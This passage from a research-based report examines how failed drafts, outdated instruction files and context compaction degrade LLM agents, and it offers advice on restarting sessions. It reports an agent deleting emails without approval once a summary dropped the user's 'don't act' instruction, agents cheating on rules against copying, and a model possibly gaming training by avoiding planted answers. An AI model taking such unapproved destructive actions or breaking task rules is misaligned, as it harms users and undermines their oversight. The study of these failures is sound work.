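| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 / 66.8 | 66.9 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 48.2 | 84.4 / 68.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 / 57.6 | 43.8 / 22.7 | 46.3 / 27.0 | 65.6 / 58.4 |

Filtering beat the unedited draft in all 48 comparisons (six models on eight tasks), but it beat a clean start in only 19. It takes three calls and mostly returns the model to the performance it would have had without the draft, so a user who can start again has little reason to filter.

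Rewriting was less reliable, probably because the model has to read the bad draft closely to correct it. Where rewriting did beat a clean start, as with GPT-OSS-120B on the contest problems, the model may just have benefited from a second try. A majority vote over several independent attempts would be a better baseline, since voting worked well for GPT-OSS-20B when repeated revision made its answers worse.

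### What a failed attempt is worth

Deleting a failed attempt also deletes the information about what didn't work. This matters more when the failure rules out a larger share of the possibilities. In the Game of 24, four different numbers allow 7,680 expressions (24 orders, 64 choices of operations and 5 ways to place the brackets), though many are equivalent, so one failed expression rules out almost nothing. On a question with four options, one wrong answer rules out a quarter of the possibilities and raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%.

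The experiments with warnings partly follow this pattern. When told that a draft's answer was wrong, most models scored above their clean-slate level on MMLU-Redux questions but not on GPQA, although both tests have four options per question. On the Game of 24, all six models that Cheng and colleagues warned still scored below their clean-slate level.

Someone who restarts a session can keep the full attempt, keep one line about what failed and why, or keep nothing. On hard problems, the open-weight models usually did better with nothing than with the full attempt. The choice made much less difference for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most experienced users would probably keep the single line, but no one seems to have tested that directly. Filtering keeps the good steps but leaves out the failure, and the warnings identified the failure but left the whole draft in the prompt, so neither tests the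 single line.

A direct test would use the same failed drafts and add only one sentence from each to an otherwise clean prompt. One version could give just the failed answer, and another could add the reason it failed, which needs a separate test because it may be wrong. If wrong, a note that "the bug is not in the resend function" could steer the next attempt away from the bug, and Nakayashiki's agents rarely checked memories that sounded settled. It seems safer to record what someone tried and what happened. The note "Two edits to the resend function, duplicates continue" gives nearly the same information without drawing a conclusion about where the bug is.

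### Separate contexts for sub-tasks

A harness can also give part of the work to another agent with its own window, so any failed attempts stay out of the main context. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem worked in separate contexts, but nobody ran the same project in one long context for comparison.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways to shorten an agent's history and leaves sub-agents for future work. It cites tests by Zhang and colleagues (2025) of recursive language models, which keep a long text outside the context window and query parts of it with fresh calls. The recursive models outperformed a summarising agent built on GPT-5, which scored 70.5 on a search task but only 0.1 on a task whose answer depended on almost every line of the text. In both tasks the text was available from the start, whereas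 a coding agent produces much of its context as it works.

Separate contexts can also lose information when one agent hands work to another. A sub-agent receives only what the main agent passes on. If the user asked for no changes to live customer records and the main agent leaves that out, the sub-agent has no access to that instruction.

### What summaries leave out

Most harnesses handle long sessions with compaction. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project that analyses recorded agent sessions, found at least one compaction in 4.4% of 5,319 Claude sessions and 17.4% of 2,739 Codex sessions. Codex sessions with at least one averaged 4.2. Most compactions followed a tool result rather than a user message (67% for Claude and 82.5% for Codex), so the user often had no natural moment to repeat an instruction that the summary had dropped.

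Wang and colleagues asked an agent running on GPT-OSS-120B to review an inbox and suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After the harness summarised the history and a scripted message asked the agent to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the sessions.

The request to continue came only after compaction, so it might have caused some of the deletions by itself. Comparing the summaries gives better evidence that losing the instruction mattered. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary had lost the instruction, but in only 2 of the 25 whose summary had kept it. Repeating the instruction in the next user message lowered the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. One summary had described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails. Such a summary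 is false evidence about what the user wants, which may be why repeating the instruction didn't prevent all the deletions.

#### How much gets lost, and what kind

Wang and colleagues found in their larger test that the shortened contexts kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Late instructions usually survived more often than early ones, and emphasizing an instruction helped a little. When GPT-OSS-120B wrote the summary using Anthropic's prompt, adding "This is an important constraint" raised the share of instructions kept in tool-use sessions from 9.1% to 22.0%.

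Salle and colleagues got a much better figure from real work. They extracted 269 requirements from 44 recorded Claude Code sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of them. Part of the gap arises because over a third of their requirements described what to build, which summaries seldom lose, while Wang and colleagues counted only instructions about how to do a task. Without the descriptions of what to build, the share kept falls to about 74%.

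The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the models and texts. Wang and colleagues used mostly smaller open-weight models, and two of their three main tests joined separate conversations, so the instruction had little to do with most of the surrounding text. The 81% is likely closer to what a Claude Code user would see, though the loss was 24.5% instead of 19% when a second model was the judge.

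Both studies found that instructions about how to work are often lost. In the real sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what to build from the files it has already written, but not that the user wants to approve every deletion, because that instruction exists only in the conversation.

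Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules, which banned copying the original, using the internet, and submitting work derived from the original. When an agent's context was compacted, the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary still omitted about 0.9 of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted 1.9. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. The increase over a run may partly reflect a change in which models the summaries came from, since the GPT models often compacted 15 or more times per run and may supply most of the late summaries. The omissions don't explain why agents broke the rules, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

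#### Task scores after compaction

Ordinary benchmark scores would not have shown these losses. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. However, GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower with early compaction when reproducing research papers, with 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more.

No alternative beat a plain summary written by the model itself. Removing old reasoning before the summary cut GPT-5.4's score on the research papers from 0.59 to 0.43, and so did letting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary. Neither change clearly lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score. Saving the full history to a file for the agent to consult didn't help. However, the test used three papers with two runs of each, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

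A harness can also shorten the context by replacing old tool results with a placeholder instead of writing a summary. Lindenbauer and colleagues (2025) found that this solved as many software tasks as summarising did, at lower cost. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) interprets this as evidence that constraints are lost because the context is rewritten, not because it is shortened. That may be true, but the comparison can't show it because, as Salle and colleagues point out, both methods kept the original task prompt, so neither could have lost the rules in it.

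#### Keeping the user's limits in a separate list

Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy out any lasting instruction. The harness then added this list to the end of the summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the instructions. On two-option test questions, the share of answers that complied rose from about 54%, close to guessing, to between 93% and 96%. This is the strongest result of any edit to compaction, and it requires no change to the main model.

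A list of standing rules can become outdated like any instruction file, so it needs a way to remove instructions that the user has withdrawn. Other work reported in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests that such removal is important. Once earlier facts had reversed, memory stores that only added entries did worse than no memory, while stores that revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate.

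### Training against planted errors

All these edits take effort in every session. Training might let a model cope with a bad context unaided.

Nam and colleagues trained three small models with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers. In one version, the training prompts also contained planted mistakes. They trained on a set of science questions to improve logical reasoning, and separately on questions about people's thoughts to improve social reasoning. The table shows average scores after three wrong assistant replies, for logical and then social reasoning:

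| Model | Ordinary training | Training with planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.5 / 46.3 | 42.8 / 62.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 28.8 / 24.8 | 46.4 / 62.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6 / 47.3 | 58.4 / 65.2 |

They report that, compared with ordinary training, training with planted errors raised scores by 43% after wrong assistant replies and by 60% after a wrong suggestion from the user. Their published averages support the 60% figure but give about 38% for assistant replies. Qwen3-4B, the strongest model, did not improve in logical reasoning.

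Some of the gain reflects the harm done by ordinary training. After a wrong suggestion from the user, Qwen2.5-3B scored 71.6% on the science questions before any training, 14.4% after ordinary training and 91.5% after training with planted errors. Ordinary reinforcement learning had apparently made the model much more likely to accept the suggestion, so training with planted errors looks better compared with ordinary training than with no training.

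If every planted answer in training is wrong, a model could also learn to score well by never choosing an answer that is already in the context. After three wrong replies, Gemma-2-2B scored 4.0% on GPQA with ordinary training and 33.8% when trained with planted errors. Ruling out the planted answer and guessing among the other three would give 33.3%. The match might be a coincidence, since 33.8% could be the model's own ability. Planting correct answers in the test would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that had learned to avoid planted answers would reject those too.

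The gains also didn't reliably carry over to live conversations in which the model had to correct its own mistakes. Nam and colleagues explain that their training protects an ability the model already has, so it isn't enough for a model that couldn't solve the problem to begin with. This limits the training's value for the billing agent, whose first two attempts failed without any planted error.

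#### Training a model to restart

Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to respond differently to good and bad drafts. They built 80,000 examples. In half of them, the model checks a wrong draft, rejects it and then works through the problem from the beginning. In the other half, it checks a correct draft and reuses the answer. The scores are from before and after training:

| Contest | Wrong draft | Correct draft | No draft, before training |
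|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.5 → 40.6 | 73.1 → 50.6 | 51.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 → 20.7 | 73.6 → 49.0 | 51.9 |
| HMMT 2024 | 13.3 → 19.2 | 70.3 → 44.9 | 40.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 21.2 → 27.8 | 76.8 → 49.1 | 58.6 |

Wrong drafts did less harm after training, but the recovery was large only on AIME 2024. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems added 5 points at most. However, the trained model got little or no benefit from a correct draft, even though half of its training examples taught it to use one.

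Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often drafts are right. If training gains $g$ points with a wrong draft and loses $l$ points with a correct one, it helps overall only when the share of correct drafts is below

$$q^* = \frac{g}{g + l}$$

That figure is 51% on AIME 2024 and between 7% and 19% on the other three contests, so on those three the trained model would do worse in any system whose drafts are right at least 20% of the time.

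These scores are direct evidence that a model can lose useful context when it learns to discount bad context. The same could happen with instructions. A model that learns to override a user who says "I think the answer is 12" might become less willing to rely on a user who says "the tests are in the checks folder". Training would need many cases in which the user is right, and a separate test of whether the model still follows instructions. Some of the fine-tuning against distress similarly left Gemma worse at repairing wrong steps.

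### Developers' advice and the evidence for it

Developers already recommend some of these edits or build them into their tools. The UK AI Security Institute documents two options for Inspect, its software for testing models. One removes old reasoning and then old tool results. The other writes a summary, and its default prompt has headings for the task overview, current state, important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve. The prompt has no separate heading for limits on how to do the task, although summaries lose these most often.

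Anthropic offers both options to developers, and Codex also summarises. Here is how some of the current advice and defaults compare with the tests:

| Advice or default | Where it comes from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear old tool results | Anthropic, UK AISI | Tested. Anthropic reports a 29% gain on an internal search test; Salle and colleagues found little change |
| Clear old reasoning | Anthropic, UK AISI | Tested before a summary. GPT-5.4 lost 16 points on research papers; Claude Opus 4.6 had no clear loss |
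| Summarise when the window fills up | Anthropic, OpenAI | Tested. Task scores mostly hold, but many limits on how to work disappear |
| Let a second agent do the reading | Anthropic | No controlled comparison with one long context |
| Add new settings without editing old ones | OpenAI's Codex | It saves computation; its effect on behaviour seems untested |
| Remove old cautions from an agent's notes | Anthropic | No published test; experiments with stale files support it indirectly |

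The company that sells the feature reported the 29% figure. Search tasks are also a favourable case because they produce a lot of tool output that the agent never needs again.

Codex adds new settings to the context without editing the old ones, which remain as stale instructions. Murshed's dates and Xu and Wu's sentence about precedence both helped models choose between conflicting texts, so naming the replaced setting in the new message would probably help.

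### The billing session rewritten

On this evidence, the user should start a new session instead of asking for a third attempt in the old one. Some of the repairs have to happen outside the conversation, because the new agent will read the same files:

| In the old context | Change | Finding behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The line in AGENTS.md about tests/unit | Name the checks folder instead | Agents nearly always used the old path when the test command was outdated, and never when it was corrected |
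| Old tests that still pass | Delete them, or move any useful ones to checks | Agents recovered from a wrong path when it produced an error, and these tests produce none |
| The two edits in the code | Undo them after checking that neither fixed part of the problem | Code got worse from one extension to the next even when each started without the old conversation |
| The model's two replies | Leave them out | Wrong attempts lowered accuracy on retries in tests by Cheng and colleagues and Nam and colleagues |
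| The fact that both edits failed | Keep it in one sentence | Not tested directly; knowing that an answer was wrong helped on some exam questions |
| The angry message | Keep the complaint and ask for a test that shows the bug | Tone mostly had little effect on accuracy, so the gain comes from the added information |

The new request could then read: "Some customers get two invoices for one order. Two changes to the function that resends failed invoices didn't stop it, and I've undone both. Write a test in the checks folder that fails because of the duplicates, then find the cause and fix it. Show me the test failing before the fix and passing after it."

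This request leaves out the code of both failed edits and any statement blaming the model for them. Leaving out only the blame would probably not be enough, because wrong drafts lowered GPT-OSS-20B's scores even when other models had written them. The request also leaves open whether the resend function is at fault, since the two failed edits make that unlikely but don't rule it out.

A user who wants to set limits, such as no changes to live customer records, can put them in the request if the session is short. If the work might last through several compactions, AGENTS.md is safer, provided the harness reloads it after each one, as Claude Code does with a project's main instruction file. The user should delete temporary limits from the file when the job is done, or agents will keep following them in later sessions.
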